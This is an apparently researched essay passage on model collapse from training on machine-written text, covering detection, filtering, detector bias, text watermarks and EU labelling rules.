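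Classification is more vulnerable to unmarked model output. Suppose a model has to learn a cutoff on a line that separates two classes. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, picks the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Amin and colleagues prove that repeating this on a growing, unmarked mixture of human and model data can leave a permanent error once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. If the first model gets a rarely seen region wrong, most of the later labels there repeat the mistake, and training on them reproduces it.

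This seems to contradict Bakshi and Chakraborty, whose models recover when only a tenth of the data, or even less, is human. The results differ because a model that estimates frequencies moves slightly towards the truth whenever some correct examples arrive, whereas one that has to choose a single rule can ignore them entirely. Language models do some of both. Suppose 60 percent of the texts that mention a composer give a wrong birth date that came from an earlier model, and 40 percent give the right one. A model trained on them may assign roughly those probabilities to the two dates, but if it always gives its most probable answer, it will give the wrong date every time. When users publish those answers, the right date becomes even rarer.

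Even coarse records can help. One of Amin and colleagues' weighting schemes counts the original batch in full and every later batch at a fraction $1-\lambda$, and it beats equal weighting when the synthetic share is high enough. An archive that records when each batch arrived and roughly how much of it is synthetic would be enough to use this scheme, and individual documents would not need labels.

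Amin and colleagues also describe two algorithms that learn the correct rule at any level of contamination if computing time is unlimited. Their framework lets an algorithm use the earlier models as well as the data. This helps in a setting without random errors because a label that differs from the one the previous model would have given must be human. Old models are therefore worth keeping along with old text, although matching a web page to the model that may have written it is far harder.

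Labelling each example also lets the developer give synthetic data less weight. Synthetic examples reduce random error but add some bias, so including them at a lower weight makes sense when human examples are scarce. As human data grows, the random error shrinks but the bias remains, so the best weight for synthetic data falls. Dohmatob and colleagues conclude that weighting cannot eliminate strong collapse in general. They also analysed a more elaborate method, in which each new model relabels the synthetic examples before the next round of training. With half of the data real, this restored the normal rate of improvement but still did worse than training on the real half alone.

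Deleting whatever a detector flags also shrinks the dataset. Suppose a developer has 1,000 new examples, 100 of them human. The detector from the earlier 100-document example wrongly flags 10 percent of human texts and misses 20 percent of synthetic ones, so deleting everything it flags leaves 90 human and 180 synthetic examples. This raises the human share from a tenth to a third, but Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula gives a long-run error of about 6.6 times $R_0$ for the filtered data, compared with 5.2 times for the unfiltered data, because the smaller dataset brings more sampling error. If the developer screens about 3,700 examples, so that 1,000 remain after filtering, the error drops to 1.8 times $R_0$. In this example, filtering lowers the error only if the developer has enough extra material to replace what is deleted.

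### Showing the labels to the model

A developer can also keep the synthetic examples in a way that lets the model distinguish them from human ones. The best-known case is in machine translation. Someone with plenty of Romanian text but few translations can use back-translation, which means machine-translating the Romanian into English and then training an English-to-Romanian model on the resulting pairs. Researchers had found that this worked better when they added random noise to the machine-made English, and they assumed the extra variety was the reason.

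*Tagged Back-Translation* (Caswell, Chelba and Grangier, 2019) showed that adding noise to back-translated sentences helped mainly by marking them as synthetic. Putting a special token before each synthetic sentence worked as well as noise for English-to-German translation, and better for English-to-Romanian. The model could then learn from the synthetic pairs without treating machine-generated English as typical of what users would type.

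Language models pose a harder problem because in ordinary pretraining they learn to produce the synthetic text itself, whereas in back-translation the synthetic text is only the input and the model learns to produce a sentence that a person wrote. A tag might still let a language model distinguish the two styles, so that a user could ask for the human one, but it would not supply facts missing from the human text.

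A later method uses the web address as the tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each page's address before its text for most of training, then left addresses out at the end so that the model would work normally without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched standard training with a third less data. This is good evidence that models can use information about sources, but the study did not test recursive training, and an address does not show whether a person wrote the page.

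### Checking synthetic data before using it

The discussion so far has assumed that synthetic data goes into training unchecked, but developers often use human reviewers, other models or software tests to discard bad examples first. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyse a verifier that can only accept or reject each example. The verifier uses an approximation of the correct rule, and it accepts an example if the example's answer is close enough to what that approximation predicts.

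Filtering of this kind removes some of the random error but biases the model towards outputs the verifier favours. If the verifier is reasonably accurate and the first model is poor, the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias. Over many rounds, the model converges on the centre of the verifier's knowledge. A stricter verifier changes the speed of convergence but not the endpoint. Unless the verifier is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

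Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how large the early gains can be. An image model was trained on 500 real digits, then retrained for 40 rounds on its own output, filtered by a verifier. By the end, its digits looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real ones. Without the filter, the digits degenerated. The image model saw no further real digits, so the additional information must have come from the verifier.

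If the verifier for a corpus is a model, the question of human data applies to it too, and someone has to ask what it learned from and whether its training data was separable. A verifier that classifies dialect as bad grammar will remove the dialect in every round. A program that runs generated code against tests doesn't have that problem, but no comparable program exists for memoir or local history. Yi and colleagues also discuss research on selection by human preference, in which models converge on the most preferred kind of output and lose variety.

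Human checking is expensive, so it matters which examples people check. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) borrows from boosting, an older technique that combines many weak learners into a strong one. It finds that results improve when people focus their labelling on the examples that are hardest for the model.

Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, train a filter to pull each new model back towards an estimate made from examples labelled as good, so the method needs some trusted examples. They claim to prevent collapse with datasets of constant size, but their proof assumes that the random error added in each round shrinks to zero, which they justify by letting the datasets grow. Their experiments also use only simple statistical distributions.

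### Synthetic data on purpose

Developers now use synthetic data at almost every stage of training. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes Nvidia's software for producing such data, reports that rewritten and expanded web text commonly adds tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining. K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens are at the upper end of that range. After pretraining, developers use generated instructions, preferences and worked reasoning to teach particular skills. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 models on synthetic data for code, science, database queries, web search and tool use, among other things.

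A typical process in Nvidia's software generates candidate records from existing documents or a planned range of topics, then screens them with automatic checks and a model that evaluates them. The software keeps the rejected records and the reasons they failed, so the developer can see what the filter is removing. This is quite different from training a model on its own output without checks. Greco and colleagues are describing their own company's product, so their report is better evidence of what developers do than of how well it works.

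They also cite a large study by Kang and colleagues (2025), which found that models needed fewer tokens to reach a given error when trained on a mix of rephrased and ordinary web text, but not when trained on rephrased text alone. A rewritten page can be cleaner and easier to learn from than the original. But the rewriting model can draw only on the page and its own training, and it may remove unusual details as noise.

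Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have kept improving through 2025 and 2026 while developers trained them on more and more synthetic data. This refutes the prediction that any substantial amount of model output ruins the next model. The improvement fits the mathematical theory reasonably well, because these developers keep their old human data, collect new data and check much of what they generate, and models can improve in theory under those conditions.

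The continued improvement of models is weaker evidence about the machine text that developers pick up from the web without knowing it. Better algorithms, more computing power and careful selection all improve models, and could hide a loss caused by worse data. The most impressive gains have also come in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer. Those gains are little evidence of whether a model has lost knowledge of a regional idiom or the history of a small town. To measure any loss from the machine text directly, a developer would have to find that text, then train the same model once with it and once without it.

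## How much of the web is machine-written, and can it be sorted out afterwards?

Few publishers label machine-written text, so researchers have to estimate how common it is by running samples of the web through a detector. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of the 49 archives that Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. They scored the pages with Open Pangram, a freely available detector that rates text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-generated), and counted any page at 0.2 or above as showing signs of machine writing or editing.

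In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages reached that score, but many of the rest were too old for a chatbot to have written them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35 percent reached it. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, however, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web.

Machine text was much more common on commercial sites. In the 2026 samples, the detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages and about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages, which belong mostly to American universities and government bodies. It flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake. On .edu and .gov, the earlier rate was roughly half a percent, so the rise there is small and uncertain. The .gov figure comes from five flagged pages out of 669.

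The team also ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of pages, but detectors that each flag only a few pages will agree on most pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. These figures imply that when at least one detector flagged a page, both did slightly less than half the time. The overall shares they flagged were still reasonably close, so a detector can give a fair idea of how much machine text there is while being unreliable about individual pages.

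### Why the estimates differ

The claim that half of new articles are machine-written comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing agency Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words, a publication date and code that identifies it as an article. The share of new articles that were mainly machine-written reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two years, then stayed at about half.

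This differs from 10 percent mainly because Graphite counted pages published in each quarter, whereas Bestvater and colleagues counted everything in the archive, including old pages. If a site has 900 old human pages and adds 100 new ones, half of them machine-written, the machine share is 50 percent of the new pages but 5 percent of the site. Graphite also left out shops, forums and home pages. Its sample probably leans towards sites that want search traffic, because publishers add article code largely for search engines.

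In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive and found that, by mid-2025, about 35 percent of newly published websites contained machine-generated or machine-assisted text. The figure for dated pages in the Pew sample is also 35 percent, but the match is partly coincidence, since those pages were published over more than three and a half years rather than only in 2025.

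A later study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), used the same archive and free detector as Pew and got a much higher figure. It analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl archives, and estimates that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained machine-written or machine-edited text. For English-only pages, the estimate is 32.8 percent. The study included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58 percent of what Common Crawl captures, and corrected for machine text that the detectors missed.

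Those two choices may explain most of the gap. If short pages were equally common in the Pew sample, and the detector flagged none of them and missed 28 percent of the machine text on longer pages, it would measure a true share of 32.8 percent as about 14 percent.

Visokay and colleagues also find that growth in the machine-written share has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 to 8.1 since January 2025, while Graphite reports a plateau. Both could be right, because if half of all new pages are machine-written, the share in the whole archive keeps climbing towards half. But a constant share of new pages wouldn't make that climb accelerate, so something else must be changing, such as the amount of machine text on pages that aren't articles.

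A training corpus selected from a crawl may contain a different share of machine text than the crawl as a whole. Machine text made up 27.5 percent of pages on the least linked-to sites, a group that includes small businesses and personal pages, and 11.6 percent on the most linked-to ones. A developer who favours well-known sites will collect less machine text but also lose a lot of writing by ordinary people.

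### What a detector does to a million pages

Suppose a developer has a million pages, 10 percent of them machine-written, and a detector that catches 95 percent of machine text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. The detector flags 95,000 of the 100,000 machine pages and 9,000 of the 900,000 human ones. Deleting the flagged pages leaves 896,000, of which 5,000, or about 0.56 percent, are machine-written. That is far below the original 10 percent but still above the 0.1 percent in Dohmatob and colleagues' theorem.

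The same detector gives very different results when the starting share changes:

| Machine share before filtering | Human pages deleted | Machine pages left | Machine share afterwards | Human share of deleted pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,990 | 50 | 0.005% | 91% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 5,000 | 0.56% | 9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 25,000 | 4.8% | 1% |

In an archive from before ChatGPT, nearly every page a detector would remove was written by a person, so it makes more sense to rely on the crawl date than to run the detector. In a collection of recent articles, about one in 21 of the pages left after filtering is still machine-written.

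Free detectors often do worse than this on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1 percent of human text in standard tests, but it flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages archived before 2022. It detected about 72 percent of the fully machine-written English text in a large benchmark. At those rates, filtering the corpus with 100,000 machine pages would delete 40,500 human pages and leave 28,000 machine pages, which would make up 3.2 percent of the remaining corpus.

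Commercial detectors are more accurate. Pangram 4, the company's paid product, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Graphite found that its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 percent of old articles and on average missed less than 2 percent of new machine-written ones. Those machine-written articles were fairly easy to detect, though, because models wrote them entirely and nobody edited them.

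The better detectors are also expensive. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates that checking 100,000 websites would cost more than $100,000 with Pangram's commercial detector and about $300 with the free Binoculars. It checks 15 pages per site, so at the same rates, a monthly Common Crawl archive of 2.2 billion pages would cost roughly $150 million with Pangram or $440,000 with Binoculars.

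The free detector, Binoculars, also goes out of date. In 2025, it identified nearly all the test sites that He and Govindan made with Wix's AI website builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, they made 67 more sites, and Binoculars identified none of them. It also missed test sites written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector, however, caught all the new Wix sites.

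### Correcting the total

Someone who doesn't know which flags are mistakes can still correct the total. Let $\pi$ be the true machine share, $s$ the sensitivity (the share of machine pages that the detector catches) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of human pages that it wrongly flags). The share of pages flagged is then

$$q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

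This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the million-page example, the detector flags 10.4 percent of pages, and $(0.104-0.01)/(0.95-0.01)$ recovers the true 10 percent. If 1 percent of human pages in the July 2026 Pew sample were wrongly flagged, correcting the measured 10 percent gives 9.6 percent at a sensitivity of 95 percent and 12.7 percent at a sensitivity of 72 percent.

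The false-positive rate is the easier error rate to measure, because people wrote nearly all pages from before 2022. But it depends on the rest of the procedure as well as the detector. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of old .com pages in the Pew study and 5.2 percent in the one by Visokay and colleagues, who extracted the text and chose the threshold differently. In their study, it also flagged 28.5 percent of old pages that combined English with another language. Old pages also can't show how often a detector misjudges what people write today. The rate may have risen if people have begun to write more like chatbots.

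A detector's measured sensitivity depends on which known machine-written text researchers test it on. Pangram had trained its free detector on part of one of the test collections. If Visokay and colleagues had counted results from that collection, the measured sensitivity would have risen from 0.725 to 0.899, and their estimate of machine text would have been about 20 percent too low. They also estimated error rates separately for different kinds of pages and included the uncertainty about those rates in the final range. Their figure for pages with no English, 17 percent, is the least certain, because the detector caught only 36 percent of machine text in a multilingual test.

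A corrected total is enough for Amin and colleagues' weighting scheme, but not for deciding which pages to delete.

### Whose writing gets deleted

Losing 1 percent of human pages would hardly matter if a detector made its mistakes at random, but a detector may flag some kinds of writing far more often than others. Suppose 900 of the 900,000 human pages are in a rare regional style, and the detector wrongly flags 30 percent of those. The overall false-positive rate rises only from 1 percent to about 1.03 percent, yet the corpus loses 270 of the 900 pages. Recursive training loses rare material by chance, whereas a biased filter removes the same kind of material from every new crawl, so filtering meant to protect rare material may reduce it.

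The best-known evidence of such bias comes from a 2023 study of seven detectors, summarised in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025). One detector flagged nearly 98 percent of English-exam essays by Chinese students as machine-written. The detectors rarely flagged essays by native speakers. The usual explanation is that many detectors flag text that a language model can easily predict, and learners tend to use common words and simple sentences.

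Newer evidence is more mixed. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on 135,389 academic texts by non-native English speakers, each paired with a version professionally edited by a native speaker. On the original manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One detector, Binoculars, flagged almost none of them, while four simple detectors flagged nearly all.

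Editing lowered the share of texts flagged by one detector, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, but raised the share flagged by another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. Each pair of texts had the same author and content, so these detectors were reacting to style. Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native-speaking authors, so they can't say how much more often non-native authors are misjudged.

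The direction of the bias also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers, the opposite of the pattern in English.

Some autistic writers report that people have falsely accused them of using AI. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested whether detectors are biased against them by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through one. It flagged 1.9 percent of posts from autism forums and 1.5 percent from general ones. Among longer posts, cut to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The differences are statistically significant, but the detector dates from 2019, and the forum where someone posts is only a rough guide to whether they are autistic.

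Subject matter and page layout can cause mistakes too. One of the human sites that He and Govindan misclassified hosts the Bible, which language models can predict very well because it appears so often in their training data. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives cluster on particular sites, probably because of page templates, so a filter may remove much of a site.

Detectors that flag predictable text will usually classify eccentric prose as human. They are more likely to flag plainly worded writing from a rare source or on a rare subject, such as a language learner's account of village life. If few other people have written about that village, removing the account may cost the corpus facts as well as a style.

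### Resampling instead of deleting

Deletion turns an uncertain score into a yes-or-no decision. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, used the score as a weight instead. If the detector gives text $i$ a probability $q_i$ of being machine-written, the chance of picking that text on each draw is

$$w_i = \frac{(1-q_i)^b}{\sum_j(1-q_j)^b}$$

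They then draw a new training set at random with these weights, allowing each text to appear up to ten times. With $b=1$, a text that scores 0.2 is four times as likely to come up as one that scores 0.8. With $b=2$, it is sixteen times as likely. Human writing mistaken for machine output can still get into the training set, but is less likely to.

The team trained their detector on human text and the output of 27 language models. The detector was right 95 percent of the time on text similar to its training data, and 86 percent of the time on kinds of text and a model that were not in that data.

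They tested the method on two small language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They fine-tuned each one on Wikipedia text, had it continue human-written openings, and used the results to fine-tune the next generation, for nine rounds. Under pure replacement, SmolLM2's perplexity rose from 13 to 89 with beam search, but only to 15 when the model picked words at random according to their probabilities. This supports the suspicion that beam search made Shumailov and colleagues' experiment unusually harsh.

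In the main test of resampling, half of the available text in every round was human. Compared with training on all the available text, resampling lowered the final model's perplexity by 26 percent in one case and by 1.5 to 4.5 percent in the other three. When only a third of the text was human, resampling lowered perplexity by 2 to 7 percent.

Drayson and colleagues say a model has collapsed if adding synthetic data makes it perform worse than a model trained on the human data alone. In the half-and-half test, resampling prevented collapse, and the resampled models even did better than models trained only on the human half, which is what a perfect filter would have kept. Part of the improvement may come from extra training, since the resampled set had about three times as many examples as the human half, counting repeats.

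The method is less promising for a real crawl because newer models write text that is harder to detect than the output of GPT-2 or SmolLM2. Resampling might also underweight writing by non-native speakers, because the method's detector was trained on the same collection as the MAGE detector, which misclassified a sixth of the non-native manuscripts.

### Judging a whole site or corpus

Mistakes about individual pages matter less when someone judges many pages together. He and Govindan classified whole websites by the range of Binoculars scores across 15 pages. Using 15 pages per site instead of one cut the share of machine-written sites they missed in their tests from 15.2 percent to 1.5 percent. With 15 pages, they wrongly flagged only 0.12 percent of sites from 2014.

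This method classified 20.9 percent of sites first archived in early 2026 as mostly machine-written, compared with 2 percent of those first archived in late 2022. The paper treats these figures as minimums because the detector misses text from the newest models. A single label for a whole site is also of little use when the owner writes some articles and generates others.

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score a whole corpus at once. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how sharply the frequency of rare phrases drops off, and how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each text. Machine text tends to produce less disagreement. The score is

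$$s(C)=\sqrt{(f(C)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(C)-\mu)}$$

where $f(C)$ contains the three measurements for corpus $C$. The other two terms come from a reference sample of text from before generative AI: $\mu$ is the average of each measurement, and $\Sigma$ describes how the measurements vary and how they are related. A high score means that the corpus differs from the reference sample by more than the normal variation in human text would explain.

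In a test on 36 miniature corpora of 20 documents each, the score ranked them by share of contamination with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Vocabulary alone did slightly better, at 0.97. But the contamination was repetitive templates that the researchers had written by hand, which are much easier to notice than fluent chatbot prose. None of the experiments involved recursive training.

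Setting the threshold was also difficult. The team's first method was meant to flag 5 percent of clean documents, but it flagged 21 percent of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical ones. The team then set new thresholds using a separate set of 100 clean documents per subject, and the rates fell to between 4.4 and 6.7 percent. Most of these clean documents came from templates, so real ones may be harder to judge.

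Finally, the team planted eight invented facts in a small corpus that was 70 percent contaminated, deleted the highest-scoring parts first, and trained a small model on the rest. Even with nothing deleted, the model learned most or all of the facts, so the test could not show whether filtering helps. It did show that filtering can do harm. When the team deleted 75 percent of the corpus, they also removed some of the facts, and the model recalled two fewer.

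The score requires a reference sample of human text in each subject, and Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that there may not be enough old clinical or internal company text to make one. They did not test the score on writing by non-native speakers or on plain-language material. They expect that false positives on such text would remove writing from groups already underrepresented in training data.

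## Can text be labelled when it is produced?

Detectors can only estimate afterwards whether a model wrote a page. Labelling text when it is produced is more direct. A model can leave a statistical pattern in its choice of words (a watermark), software can attach a signed note to a file, or people can vouch that they wrote something themselves.

### Green and red words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a pattern in that choice. The software runs the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then favours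 green tokens when it picks the next one. It makes a new split for each token. If the hash also depends on a secret key, only someone with the key can reconstruct the lists.

In the strict version, the model never uses a red token. This is easy to detect but sometimes forces a bad choice. For example, "Obama" may be red just after "Barack". The softer version adds a constant $\delta$ to the model's score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by $e^\delta$, or about 7.4 when $\delta = 2$. At that setting, if half the vocabulary is green and many words would do equally well, about 88 percent of the chosen tokens will be green. But a red word with a probability of 99 percent still comes up at least 93 percent of the time, so the pattern nearly disappears where the wording is fixed.

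To test a text, someone with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens, without needing the model. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green, a person who knows nothing about the lists will use about $\gamma T$ green tokens in a text of $T$ tokens. The z-score measures how far the actual count $G$ lies above that, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

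Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and $\gamma$ is one half. The expected count is 100 and the standard deviation is about 7.07, so $z = 30/7.07 \approx 4.2$. Human text would score this high about once in 90,000 tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

In one experiment, a Meta model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote news-style passages of 200 tokens. On average, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green, and the detection test caught 98.4 percent of the passages. In the passages it missed, the model had typically reproduced memorised human text almost word for word. These misses do little harm to a corpus, since a person composed the words.

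The false-positive rate is calculated as if each token were new evidence. If a web page repeats the same phrase fifty times and one of its words happens to be green, the test counts that coincidence fifty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

### SynthID-Text and the systems that use it

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses tokens by a tournament instead of a green list. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with three rounds. The software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A keyed hash of the preceding tokens gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the software pairs the remaining candidates and keeps the one with the higher score from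 each pair, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left becomes the next token. Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds.

When two different tokens meet, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time for a token picked without a tournament. If both candidates are the same token, the match adds no evidence. A detector averages the scores over the whole text and checks whether the result is higher than chance. Averaged over all possible keys, either candidate is equally likely to win, so the tournament doesn't change the model's probabilities, whereas the green list does.

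Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by no more than 0.02 percent, which was not statistically significant. Google then added the watermark to the Gemini chatbot. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), Google also offered the tool to other developers, who can use it with their own private keys.

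Anthropic adopted a version of the method in August 2026, according to its *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). By early December, the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry the watermark worldwide, some released long before the announcement. For six of the 19, the watermark may be unreliable if a user changes settings such as the temperature, as people who generate text in bulk may well do.

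OpenAI has been more cautious. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI decided to watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the European Union. Developers who build on its models can opt in. Massin (2026), of Google, names OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia as SynthID partners, but SynthID also covers images and audio, so this doesn't show that they use it for text.

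OpenAI's detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. This is much weaker than the 2023 result. One likely reason is that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, as Dathathri and colleagues note, which leaves less room for a pattern.

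Longer texts are easier to test. With a green-list watermark, the expected z-score grows with the square root of the text's length. If OpenAI's watermark behaves similarly, its results correspond to a typical z-score of about 3.2 for 200 tokens, and a 1,000-token page would typically score about 7.

### Looking for watermarks in a web crawl

Watermarks appeal to corpus builders mainly because their detectors have a low false-positive rate. If people had written all 2.2 billion pages in a monthly Common Crawl archive, a z-score threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 66,000 of them. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent would wrongly flag 22 million. But each company has its own key, so the builder has to test every page against every key. Testing against 20 keys could produce about 1.3 million false alarms.

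A watermark can also go undetected when the marked passage is a small part of a longer page. Suppose the passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 sits among 1,800 tokens of human writing. The whole page has about 1,030 green tokens out of 2,000, and its z-score is only 1.3. To find the passage, the builder would have to test the page in pieces, and the extra tests would produce more false alarms.

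Even a correctly detected watermark shows only that a model chose the words. It can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. According to Anthropic, a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, while text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its word choices for the watermark to be detectable. If someone uses Claude to translate a grandmother's memoir, the English version will look like machine output even though she wrote the original.

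### Signed metadata

Many file formats can store a note about where the file came from. C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, makes such notes hard to forge. The note, called a manifest, contains a hash of the file's contents and statements about the file, such as that Claude generated it. The company that produced the file signs the manifest with a private key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the company.

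To check a file, software recomputes the hash and verifies the signature with the public key. The hashes won't match if someone has changed a pixel or moved the manifest to a different picture, and the signature check will fail if someone has rewritten one of the statements. A valid manifest proves that a particular company made a particular claim about the file, but the claim may still be false.

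Camera makers use the same standard, so it can support a claim that a picture is a real photograph or that a model generated it. A camera can sign an image when it takes the picture, but writing has no comparable moment of capture. A newspaper can sign an article, but the signature shows only who vouches for the text, not how it was written.

People also copy text without its file, which they usually don't do with images. Someone who copies a paragraph from a signed document into a forum post leaves the manifest behind. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) states that "free-form text cannot transport metadata". Crawl pipelines also lose the manifest when they extract the text.

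Signed metadata is more useful for text that stays in its original file, as in a publisher's own archive of PDFs. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, interprets the European code as encouraging publishers to put any detailed information they add about their content in C2PA manifests.

### Certificates of human authorship

Watermarks identify machine text, but a page without one may still be machine-written. Some writers' organisations have therefore begun to certify human writing. The Authors Guild, an American association, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. An author registers a title, declares that a person wrote the text (spelling and grammar tools are allowed), and signs an agreement to use the logo. The Guild relies mainly on the author's word, but it owns the trademark and can act against anyone who misuses it. The "Not By AI" badge for websites is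 less strict, since site owners judge for themselves whether people made at least 90 percent of the content.

Publishers could ask for stronger evidence, such as drafts, notes and correspondence with an editor. Writing software can also record how a document was written. Grammarly, for instance, offers a report that shows which parts someone typed, pasted or generated. This is good evidence that a person typed the words, but that person may have been copying from another screen.

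Nobody knows how often these certificates are wrong, but an archive could estimate the rate by auditing a random sample. If it checks 300 certified works and finds no false certificates, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would have only a 5 percent chance of producing that result. The auditors would need drafts or similar evidence, since relying on a detector would reintroduce its errors.

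A published novelist can get a certificate much more easily than someone who posts in a minority language on a local forum, so a corpus limited to certified text would probably lack much of the rare material.

### Traces in a trained model

A watermark gives ordinary prose a distinctive feature, like the name Jones Foods in Anthropic's transcripts, and a model trained on that prose may learn it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had Meta's Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a green-list watermark, and then fine-tuned Meta's older Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples.

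They then ran new watermarked text through the fine-tuned model and checked how often its predictions for the next token fell on the green list. When 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were watermarked, the p-value was below $10^{-5}$, meaning that a model that had never trained on the watermarked text would produce such a result less than once in 100,000 tests. The researchers needed the key and the model's probabilities, but not a list of the examples the model had seen. If they could see only the model's answers, about 10 percent of the examples had to be watermarked.

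The model learns which token tends to follow a particular short sequence, so the trace is strong only if the same sequences recur in the training data. In one comparison where all the training text was watermarked, the trace was very strong when the hash used one preceding token but weak when it used four. The SynthID-Text experiments used four, so if Google and Anthropic do the same in their products, text from Gemini and Claude may leave little trace.

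Fine-tuning the model again, this time on human text, weakened the evidence from a p-value of about $10^{-15}$ to about $10^{-8}$. Sander and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, with 14 million tokens. In pretraining, one company's marked output would usually be a much smaller share of the data, so the trace would probably be harder to find. A positive result also doesn't show which documents contained the marked text, so someone who wanted to remove them would still have to search the corpus.

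Later work adds traces to text to help owners prove that someone trained on their data. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) does this with watermarked rewordings of the original text. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) inserts passages about an invented entity, which the model memorises. An owner can then ask the model about the invented facts, without access to its probabilities. Both methods have a drawback for anyone preserving human data, because STAMP replaces the author's wording with a model's and the other method adds false statements.

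### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

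The code requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Text in a file that can hold metadata generally needs signed metadata too. Very short texts are exempt, so many comments and forum posts will carry no mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. Critics had complained that watermarks make writing worse, and one of the code's chairs replied that quality suffers only in very short texts.

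Signatories must also provide a way to detect their marks, but they may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts with a legitimate need. Research institutions, journalists and civil society organisations qualify, and signatories must give them free, unlimited access. A university archive could therefore check its whole collection. A commercial developer that wants to screen a training corpus for its competitors' output is not guaranteed this access.

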